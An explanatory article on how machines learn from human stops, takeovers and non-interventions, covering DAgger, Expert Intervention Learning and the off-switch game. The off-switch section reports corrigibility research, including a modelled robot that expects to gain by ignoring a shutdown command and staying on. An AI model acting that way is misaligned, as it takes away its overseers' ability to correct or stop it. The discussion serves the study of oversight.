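# Human interventions, takeovers and stop signals as evidence of preference

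## What counts as an intervention, and how machines learn from people

An intervention is any act by which a person stops, overrides or redirects a machine that is acting on its own. A safety driver who grabs the wheel of an automated car intervenes, and so does someone who cuts off a chatbot halfway through an answer. Engineers provide brakes, buttons and joysticks mainly to prevent harm, but using them is also evidence of what people want, because people tend to step in when they dislike what they expect to happen. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have built algorithms that learn from this evidence. The decision to leave the machine alone is also evidence, though weaker.

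A small delivery robot is rolling along a pavement towards a kerb. A supervisor, the person who watches the machine and can intervene, follows it on a screen and has a stop button and a joystick.

A *stop*, in which a person presses a button to halt the robot, doesn't demonstrate a better action. Someone reading the log later can tell that she preferred a halt to whatever she expected the robot to do next, but not whether she objected to its speed, its angle or its crossing there at all.

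She can take the joystick, drive the robot to a ramp a few metres further on and hand control back. This is a *takeover*, and the log records an alternative to the robot's behaviour as well as a rejection of it. The alternative may not be the best one, because she had to carry it out at short notice with a joystick.

She can also leave the robot in control and steer it slightly to the left, or give it a different crossing point. Such a *redirection* shows which way she wants the behaviour to change.

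*Non-intervention* is a stretch of time in which the supervisor could have intervened and did not. It supports at most the conclusion that the robot's behaviour was good enough to leave alone, and only if she was watching.

These acts fit fairly well into a scheme from *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that keep a human teacher in the learning loop. Some feedback evaluates what the machine did, and some shows how to do the task. Either kind can be absolute or relative to the machine's current behaviour. A stop is only an evaluation. A takeover is an absolute correction, because the person demonstrates the action outright, while a nudge to the left is relative and leaves open how far to go. Evaluations alone are easy to give, because the teacher need not know the right action. But according to the survey, one mistaken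 punishment takes many further pieces of feedback to undo, because it doesn't show what the machine should have done instead.

### State, action, reward and value

The *state* is the machine's situation at one moment. For the robot, this includes its position, speed and heading, the height of the kerb, and perhaps whether it is raining. An *action* is what the machine does next, such as rolling on or turning. A *policy* is the machine's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over time. *Reward* is a number expressing how good a state, action or trajectory is by the person's standards. *Value* is the total reward expected over time, starting from a state or from an action in a state.

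Suppose the supervisor values a delivered parcel at 10 points, a robot on its side in the road at −50, the delay of a detour at −1, and a robot that halts without delivering at 0. Going straight over the kerb tips the robot over one time in ten and delivers the parcel otherwise, so its value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The ramp is safe but requires a detour, so its value is 10 − 1 = 9. Stopping has a value of 0.

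What the supervisor does depends as much on her equipment as on her wishes. If she has only a stop button and knows the odds, she leaves the robot alone, because going straight is worth 4 and stopping is worth 0, even though she would much rather it used the ramp. If she has a joystick that takes no effort to use, she takes over, though her wishes are the same. In the rain the robot tips over three times in ten, which lowers the value of going straight to −8. The supervisor with only the button now presses it, but nothing in the log indicates that she wanted the robot to use the ramp.

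The robot has none of these numbers. If they exist at all, they are in the supervisor's head. Some algorithms treat the intervention as a reward signal, usually a penalty. In an older approach, the robot copies what a competent person does, without using a reward.

### Copying an expert, and why small errors grow

Copying of this kind is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is *behavioural cloning*. An expert performs the task while a computer records each state and the action the expert took in it. An ordinary supervised learning algorithm, like those used to filter spam, then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state.

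A robot's errors change where it is, and so what it has to deal with next, unlike a spam filter's errors, which don't affect which emails arrive. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a small drone learning to fly through a forest by copying a human pilot. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recorded flying was straight, with trees off to the side. The drone copied the pilot imperfectly and ended up heading directly for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been, and the data contained no examples of the hard turn it needed.

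*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how many mistakes a machine can make when it copies demonstrations. Suppose the machine errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in states like those in the demonstrations, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations never went, and it gets every remaining step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over all the steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the task's length; the bound is usually stated as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the machine would average 0.1 mistakes per run if it recovered from each one, and up to about 5 if it never recovered. Doubling the task's length raises these figures to 0.2 and about 20.

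More demonstrations do not necessarily help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tested a cloned policy that steered a kart in a video game, on a track the kart could fall off. Extra laps from the human expert did not improve the policy, because the laps were all much alike and none contained a recovery. In a second game, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

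Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy is the one that best fits the recording.
2. That policy runs by itself, and the expert supplies, for every state it visits, the action she would have taken there.
3. The new pairs join the old ones, and the algorithm fits a fresh policy to the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for some number of rounds, the researchers keep the policy that does best in validation.

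In early rounds the expert may also take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states. The kart trained this way almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and it never fell off after 15.

The theory now measures the error rate, ε, on states that the policy itself brings about. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is linear in the length of the task, T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and handles the rest. It is small for a robot drifting on a wide pavement, but may be very large for one with a wheel over the kerb. If u grows in proportion to T, the advantage over cloning disappears.

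This contrast between quadratic and linear growth was the textbook account for over a decade, but two papers from 2024 qualify it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can also achieve linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions about the class of policies, interaction with the expert brings no improvement. That proof measures the amount of expert data in whole trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures it in labelled states instead, and proves that interactive labelling does better than cloning where mistakes are easy to recover from.

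The results are worse for machines that steer by continuous amounts. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic copy makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system naturally damps disturbances. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not cover these cases, because it requires the copy to match the expert more closely than is possible with continuous actions. It can help to use policies that execute several actions in one go, policies that draw their actions from a richer random distribution, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same finding that a better learning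 procedure alone does not solve the problem. These are worst cases, and in Foster and colleagues' own test on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Still, for something like the delivery robot, the case for correcting the machine in the states it actually gets into looks sound.

### Who decides when the person steps in

DAgger needs a correct action for every state the machine visits, and people are bad at supplying these actions. In the forest, the drone followed its own policy while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight. Without feedback from the drone, the pilot turned too hard. Reaction time was also a problem, since the pilot had to respond to whatever the drone had just done. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen to show where the joystick was pointing, and replayed the video at a third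 of its speed so that the pilot could label it afterwards. For safety, they also let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing. Even this early DAgger system therefore relied on interventions, and each one prevented the collection of labels that the algorithm could have used from the moments before a crash.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people each teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by ordinary demonstration and once by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards. After 60 trajectories, the robots succeeded 60% of the time with demonstrations and 40% with labels. With ten people and one task, this is a pilot study, but notably, labelling did worse despite having the better guarantee. That guarantee concerns how well the policy fits the labels,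 and these labels were poor. Labelling also wastes effort, because a robot with a bad early policy spends much of its time in situations that no competent policy would lead to, and the expert has to label those as well.

The alternative is to let the machine run and have the person act only some of the time. In *human-gated* control, the person decides when to act. The term comes from *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), in which the expert takes the wheel when she thinks it necessary and keeps it until she hands it back. In *robot-gated* control, the machine sends a request for help when some internal measure crosses a threshold.

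Human gating relies on the supervisor's own judgement of danger, so she has to watch all the time. Robot gating lets her do other things until a robot requests help. In the user study for *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), participants in the robot-gated condition played Concentration, a card-matching memory game, until a robot called for them, while those in the human-gated condition had to monitor all the robots continuously. However, a person absorbed in a card game needs time to get back into the task, and the robot has to detect when it needs help.

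When a machine decides when to ask for help, its requests often don't match the moments when a person would intervene. A common trigger is disagreement within a group of separately trained networks, which are expected to disagree in unfamiliar states. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show two ways this fails in a driving simulator. When a car ahead turned suddenly, the expert stepped in but the measure gave no warning. On a curve that the expert trusted the machine to handle, the measure triggered a request. Their own method trains a function to predict when the expert would intervene and requests help based on that prediction. Limited to 2,000 steps of expert attention, it reached 82% success, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger and about 61% for two human-gated methods.

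For those human-gated methods, every step the expert watched counted against the budget, which accounts for part of the gap. More importantly, the expert was a trained neural network that intervened whenever the action it would have taken differed from the machine's by more than a set amount, and the new method's training labels assume the same rule. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can recover an intervention rule of known form, but it didn't test whether people follow any such rule.

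The choice of gate also determines what evidence can be collected. When the machine chooses when to hand over control, the person's actions afterward are informative, but the timing of the handover is not. Her silence beforehand isn't informative either, because she was matching cards rather than watching. The timing is evidence about her only when she is watching and free to act.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats the timing of interventions as data in its own right. It assumes that the supervisor has a region of good-enough behaviour in mind, leaves the machine alone while it stays inside that region, and takes over as soon as it leaves. On that assumption, each period without intervention shows that the behaviour was good enough and each takeover shows that it no longer was, whatever the person does with the controls. An algorithm could therefore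 learn to stay inside the region from emergency stops alone, without a demonstration of better behaviour.

Suppose two supervisors both steer a delivery robot to a ramp. One takes the joystick three metres before the kerb, the other when the front wheels are already over the edge. An algorithm that copies only their steering learns much the same thing from both. The difference in timing might mean that the first supervisor disliked the whole approach and the second disliked only the last few centimetres. Or the second might have had the same wishes as the first but reacted slowly or looked away. The central question is what one can infer from the fact that a person intervened, and from when she did, apart from the actions that followed.

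## Reading a stop as a choice between two futures

A stop is the easiest intervention to interpret because a supervisor with only a stop button can either press it or leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a small mathematical game to find out when a robot does better by leaving the decision to a person.

### The off-switch game

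The players are a person and a robot. The robot has one possible action, such as rolling over the kerb, and the action's utility, U, is what it is worth to the person. She knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its goal is to make the outcome as good for her as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without consulting her, which yields U.
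- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. Her decision therefore reveals the sign of U, though not its size.

Suppose crossing the kerb is worth +1 if the crossing is fine and −3 if it is harmful, and the robot assigns each a probability of 50%. Acting immediately is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.5, because half the time she approves and gains a point, and otherwise she stops the robot and loses nothing. If the robot assigns a 90% probability to the crossing being fine, waiting is still better, with an average value of 0.9 compared with 0.6 for acting immediately.

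Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the better of acting and switching off, and it is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage is the smaller of these two amounts, where E stands for an average:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

If the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting is worth the gain from the good actions she lets through, shown on the upper line. If it would otherwise have acted, waiting is worth the loss she prevents, shown on the lower line. With even odds the amounts are 0.5 and 1.5, so the advantage is the smaller one, 0.5.

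A stop is evidence about U only because a person is more likely to press the switch when U is low. A lightning strike that cut the power would also halt the robot, but it would carry no information about U, because lightning is equally likely during good and bad plans. If the switch went off at random with a fixed probability, waiting would yield U some of the time and 0 the rest, and the average can't be higher than the better of the two.

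The theorem requires that the person know U and act on it without error, that the game last a single round, and that asking her have no drawbacks. Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine what happens without these conditions in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games that includes the off-switch game.) Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be practically useless.

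Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds the conditions that the robot must maximise expected utility, be certain that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and read the person's answer correctly. In one of Neth's examples, an AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount to her between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant sometimes mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, the small advantage of asking can vanish. With these numbers, misreading slightly more than one answer in a hundred is enough.

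### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs, mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/b))

where b, which they write as β, measures how unreliable she is. At b = 0 she never errs, and as b grows her decision approaches a coin toss. If the robot's distribution over U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

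σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here C is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U. The term |μ| × C is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random, and σ² × S is what it gains because they depend on U. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure and her decisions track U. Neither condition holds in the paper's example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car's task is clear and the toddler would press a stop button for reasons that have little to do with the driving.

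A year later, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the bell curve and the exponential formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Game theory normally assumes rational players, so they represent a fallible person as a rational player with a random utility function. With probability p she maximises her real utility, and otherwise its exact opposite. Reversed utility can represent any mistake here because, with only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

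In their model the robot's best move depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(she allows it | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it | bad) × average loss

If the delivery robot's supervisor decides correctly with probability p in either case, this comes to 0.5 × p × 1 − 0.5 × (1 − p) × 3, or 2p − 1.5. It is positive only if she is right more than 75% of the time. Below that, the robot would serve her better by switching itself off than by asking.

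The formula multiplies an average error rate by an average loss, which is exact only if she errs as often over large losses as over small ones. Suppose half of the harmful plans lose 1 point and half lose 5, and she misses half of the 1-point plans and none of the 5-point plans. Her mistakes lose an average of 0.25 points per harmful plan, but the formula gives 0.75. The five numbers are enough for the delivery robot, where every loss is the same size, but not for every kind of human error.

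Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call the person who minimises her own utility counterintuitive and object that the robot in the 2017 model never learns her preferences. In their version, the person first sends the robot noisy comparisons between options, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility before deciding whether to wait. They find that if she makes errors and the robot is certain about her utility, waiting is never the best move. If the robot is uncertain, whether waiting is best depends on how noisy her choices are. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never waited.

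All these models deal with the robot's decision before the person has responded. To learn from a stop, the robot has to infer the reward from the button press.

### From the stop to the reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating any piece of human feedback as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody showed the person a list. To apply this method, a designer has to specify the choice set and say which robot trajectory each option stands for.

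For a stop, the choice set is "off" or "do nothing". "Off" stands for everything the robot did until the button press, followed by staying where it is for the rest of the task. "Do nothing" stands for the whole trajectory that the robot was carrying out. A press of the button thus becomes a comparison between two trajectories, and the probability that the person stops the robot, given a reward function r, is

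P(stop | r) = exp(β × r(halt)) / [exp(β × r(halt)) + exp(β × r(continue))]

This is a *Boltzmann* model of choice, which psychologists and economists also use. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. If rewards add up over time, the reward for whatever the robot did before the press is part of both totals and cancels out. So if a supervisor hits the button because the robot has just scraped a parked car, under this model the press is evidence only about what the robot was going to do next.

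The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. It is the inverse of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' parameter, b. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the option with the higher reward. In the limit, a stop becomes a hard constraint that the reward for halting is at least as high as the reward for continuing. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining a person who settles for a good enough average result. Of all the ways of choosing that achieve that average, the Boltzmann model has the highest entropy, so it makes the fewest further assumptions about her. A value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

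The delivery robot can serve as an example, with the rewards from the off-switch game: 0 for halting, −3 for continuing if the plan is harmful and +1 for continuing if it is fine. Let β be 1 and let the robot start with even odds. The supervisor then stops a harmful plan with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95, and a fine one with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If she presses the button, Bayes' rule gives

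P(harmful | stop) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.78

If she decides not to press it, the probability of harm drops to 6%. Other values of β give quite different answers:

| β | Stops a harmful plan | Stops a fine plan | Harm after a stop | Harm after no stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 68% | 23% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 78% | 6% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 12% | 89% | 0.3% |

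With β = 1 or 2, her decision to let the robot continue shifts the odds more than a stop does, because she hardly ever lets a harmful plan go ahead but stops a fair number of fine ones. This holds only if she actually made a decision, and an inattentive supervisor doesn't make one.

Further stops can strengthen the evidence. If she stops the same plan twice and her errors are independent, the probability of harm reaches 93%. But if she misjudges that kerb in the same way each time, the second stop adds little evidence.

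The robot's prior also matters. If it gives harm a probability of zero, no number of stops can raise that probability, and the robot has to treat every stop as a mistake. Freedman and Gleave's post gives the example of an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream, and so takes a request for chocolate as a symptom of some bias against admitting it. Carey made a related objection to the off-switch game, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in its announcement *New paper*. He would rather have a machine's obedience to shutdown commands depend on one small, verified module than on an entire prior being right.

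### What the 78% takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the supervisor compares halting with the robot's actual plan, but she compares it with the plan she expects. Suppose the robot was about to turn towards the ramp, but on her screen it seemed to be heading straight for the kerb. Suppose also that there was an even chance of her misreading the plan this way, and that she valued the misread plan at −3. She would then stop a fine plan about 60% of the time rather than 27%, and a stop would raise the probability of harm only to 61%. Jeon and colleagues already use the trajectory the person expected when they model punishment, another kind of feedback. The same substitution would work for stops if the robot could find out what she expected.

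Differences in knowledge can even reverse the meaning of a stop. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a user who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its deletion code is for. Code for the old system is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new system is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one. All four combinations are equally likely.

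A user with the old system can't see the code, so she expects running it to be worth −1, the average of +3 and −5, and she rationally stops it. A user with the new system expects an average of +2 and lets it run. If the assistant has code for the old system, a stop means that the user has the old system, where the code would have been worth +3. If she lets it run, she has the new system, where the code is worth −1. Her stop is therefore evidence that the action was good, and a robot that treated it as evidence that the action was bad would be wrong. The best joint strategy in this game has the assistant run code for the old system without asking and ask only about code for the new one. This yields 1.75 on average, against 1 if the assistant always asks.

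Mistakes about the choice set can be just as misleading. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

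The same thing can happen with the delivery robot if the supervisor's joystick has disconnected but the robot's software still counts steering to the ramp as one of her options. Suppose going straight is harmful, at −3, and the ramp is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3. She would rarely stop if she could steer to a ramp worth +2, so after she stops, the software calculates an 88% probability that the ramp is bad. The correct probability is still 50%, because she couldn't choose the ramp.

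Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grid worlds, using demonstrations rather than stops. The errors often did little harm, and the median loss in performance was zero for every type of error. The worst results came when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and didn't know about some of the options she did have. In extreme cases, her choice looked like the worst possible one for her true reward, and the robot's estimate of that reward moved towards the opposite of what she wanted.

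The example also assumes that stopping the robot takes no effort. If the supervisor has to walk outside and restart it after every stop, that effort might take 2 points off the value of stopping. She then stops a harmful plan with probability 0.73 and a fine one with probability 0.05. A stop now raises the probability of harm to 94%, since she wouldn't have gone to the trouble for a minor worry, and the absence of a stop lowers it only to 22%. A robot that ignored her effort would keep using 78% and 6%, and so underestimate the danger in both cases. The error is more serious when she doesn't stop the robot, because it would carry on with plans that it rated as almost certainly safe. Jeon and colleagues note that the person's effort could be added to the formula alongside the reward, but somebody would first have to measure it.

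A supervisor may also press the button for reasons unrelated to the robot's plan. She may catch it with her sleeve, or be new to the job and press it out of curiosity. If this happens on one occasion in five, a stop raises the probability of harm to 70% instead of 78%. If she doesn't stop the robot, the probability is still 6%, because stray presses halt the same proportion of fine and harmful plans and so don't change the ratio among the rest.

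Lowering β doesn't capture this kind of error, because mistakes in the Boltzmann model become rarer as the stakes rise, whereas a sleeve catches the button just as often when a lot is at stake. The difference matters most when harm is rare. Suppose only one plan in a thousand is harmful, and continuing with a fine one is worth 10 points rather than 1. With β = 1 and no accidents, there is a 95% chance that a stopped plan was harmful, because the supervisor would almost never choose to halt such a valuable trip. If she also presses the button by accident on 1% of trips, that chance falls to 9%. About nine in ten stops in the log are then accidents, and an algorithm that treated every stop as deliberate would learn to avoid good routes.

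### The route she never saw

Even if all four assumptions hold, a stop is evidence only of how the supervisor ranks two futures. The formula contains the reward for halting and the reward for continuing, but no term for the ramp. A stop also doesn't show that the supervisor likes where the robot halted. She may think that place is bad but better than where the robot was going.

Suppose going straight might be harmful for one of two reasons. Either the kerb is too high, in which case the ramp would solve the problem, or the supervisor doesn't want the robot on that road at all, in which case the ramp is just as bad. Before the stop, each reason has a probability of 25%, and the plan has a 50% chance of being fine. After the stop, each reason has a probability of 39%. The robot should now consider going straight more likely to be harmful, but the stop doesn't help it tell which reason is right,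 and it needs to know that to decide whether to use the ramp. Any number of further stops at the same kerb would leave the two reasons equally likely.

The probability that the ramp is bad has nevertheless risen from 25% to 39%, because under the prior an objection to the road would apply to both routes. Reward-learning systems often make similar assumptions, for instance by scoring every trajectory on a few features such as kerb height and distance travelled on the road. They can then generalise from a stop to routes that nobody has tried, but how well this works depends on the features. If the prior had treated the two routes as unrelated, the same stop would have left the probability that the ramp is bad at 25%.

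Freedman and Gleave show how this gap can lead a robot to ignore a stop. In their example, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot can infer that this action is worth zero or less, but it learns nothing about the other one. With 99 rounds left, it expects to do better by staying on and proposing the other action than by obeying. Their remedy is a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. If the person could have said "wait" and still shuts the robot down, her choice is also evidence that the other action isn't worth trying.

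A stop is more informative when the person could have done something else. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a grid world with patches of lava, where a simulated person could switch a robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every available correction ran through lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, so the person corrected the robot instead of stopping it, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered to her.

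This extra inference works only if people choose sensibly between ways of intervening. When the simulated person chose at random between stopping and correcting, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with badly wrong beliefs about the reward. Similarly, a supervisor might hit the stop button because it is nearer to her hand than the joystick. The delivery robot would then wrongly conclude that she had considered steering it to the ramp and thought that worse than stopping.

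## What it means when nobody steps in

Supervisors leave the machine alone most of the time. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms, who had control for about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 time steps. An algorithm that learns only from takeovers discards the other 80%. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) first presented in *Learning from Interventions*, also uses the steps when nobody intervenes.

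### From an episode to a score

The good-enough region that EIL relies on can include actions the supervisor wouldn't have chosen. The reasoning is that many tasks can go well in several ways, and people often don't care which one the robot picks. A robot would need her advice in every situation to learn the best action for each, but it can learn which actions she will tolerate from much less advice.

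Suppose the delivery robot rolls towards the kerb for ten steps, and the supervisor then steers it to the ramp for five. EIL sorts these steps into three segments:

- The robot's first seven steps are *good enough*, because she let them pass.
- Its last three steps are *bad*, because they led to the takeover. The designer chooses how many steps to count, and can add the first few of hers if the robot was still in trouble then.
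- Her five steps with the joystick are *intervention* steps, which the robot should copy.

The robot learns a score function, Q(s, a), which gives the cost of taking action a in state s, and it always takes the action with the lowest cost. Q often stands for value in this field, but here it doesn't predict total reward. It only has to satisfy one constraint for each kind of segment, where B is a threshold that the designer can set to 0:

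| Segment | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Intervention | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The penalties are *hinge losses*, which are zero when the cost is on the correct side and grow in proportion to the error when it isn't. Training minimises the first two penalties plus λ times the third, where λ sets how much copying her matters. With B at 0, a good-enough step with a cost of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the total, and a bad step with a cost of −0.2 adds 0.2. If she steered to the ramp when that action had a cost of 0.4, going straight 0.1 and halting 0.6, the third penalty is 0.3, because the function wrongly gave going straight a cost 0.3 lower than steering to the ramp.

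Taken literally, these penalties allow a function to learn nothing and still incur no penalty, by giving every action a cost of exactly B. Requiring a minimum gap between the costs of good and bad actions would prevent this.

Like DAgger, EIL pools the data from all rounds and refits the policy after each one. HG-DAgger does too, but trains only on the steps where the person has control. Spencer and colleagues construct an example in which a policy copies every correction perfectly but still needs correcting on every run. The delivery robot could similarly learn to turn towards the ramp once it reaches the kerb, but still drive up to the kerb each time. EIL's bad segments push the robot towards turning earlier.

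### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Its score function was a weighted sum of a few features: whether the car crossed a boundary, how sharply it turned, and how far it was from obstacles and from a reference path. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad because the car planned that far ahead.

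In simulation, EIL made smaller errors than behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger with the same amount of data, both in a straight hallway and on a right turn. But the simulated expert suited EIL very well, because it scored actions on the same features as the learner and took over whenever the cost passed a fixed threshold.

The real car practised the right turn with a human supervisor. The sample counts below are what each method needed before the car stopped colliding, and jerkiness measures how abruptly the final policy steered.

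| Method | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

Behavior cloning never learned to take the corner reliably. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much driving as EIL, so learning from the steps where the supervisor didn't intervene didn't speed up that part of the task, but it did make the steering smoother. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, and its car weaved, while EIL's car drove nearly as smoothly as the human. The supervisor had been told to intervene for jerky driving as well as collisions, and to be as consistent as possible, so her inaction was unusually informative about smoothness.

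The supervisor's strictness also matters. Spencer and colleagues varied the simulated expert's threshold for intervening. A very strict expert used more samples and kept the car out of situations it needed to learn from, while a very lax one gave it almost no feedback.

Another experiment used an inconsistent expert, a neural network playing a car-racing video game. The network often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so some bad states were labeled good and some good states were labeled bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The wrong labels can't fully explain this, because HG-DAgger doesn't use them. The erratic timing of the expert's interventions also affected which corrections each method had available to learn from.

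### Approval, indifference or no judgement

A supervisor who leaves the robot alone may *approve*, meaning she would have chosen the same action. She may be *indifferent* between several acceptable actions. Or she may have made *no judgement*, because she was looking elsewhere or couldn't tell what the robot was doing. EIL assumes that she judged the behaviour acceptable, and *MILE* (2025) points out that such methods don't model why she chose not to step in.

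In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge moves in recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing a "correct" or a "bad" button. On average, they pressed neither for 30% of the moves. The learning algorithm did best when it counted those moves as good, even if the teachers had been told it would count them as bad.

The lack of intervention may not show approval, because the recorded games were better than random play, and labelling every move good without consulting anyone worked better than labelling every move bad. The experiment offers better evidence that people were indifferent between different ways of winning. With the human feedback, the algorithm averaged 413 points on one board, compared with 372 when a simulated teacher judged the same moves. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked down any departure from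 it, whereas people seem to have accepted several.

The meaning of silence also depends on how a person usually responds. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had volunteers train a virtual dog with rewards and punishments. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so silence suggested a mistake. In only 6 sessions did the trainer usually do the reverse, punishing wrong actions and ignoring correct ones. Many of these volunteers had experience with real dogs, and responding to both kinds of action was much more common among paid online workers.

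In Loftin and colleagues' model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ+ if she thinks the action was correct and μ− if she thinks it was wrong. This gives

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

With ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, silence means it is 86% likely to be wrong. Swapping μ+ and μ− makes it 86% likely to be correct. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

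A supervisor with only a stop button cannot praise the robot, so μ+ is 1. Her silence is then evidence that the robot acted correctly, but the strength of that evidence depends on μ−, the share of apparent mistakes she lets pass. If she lets 10% pass, silence makes it 87% likely that the action was correct. If she lets 90% pass, the figure is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. If she has left, her silence is no evidence at all. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) allows for people who leave before training ends and for people who respond only some of the time.

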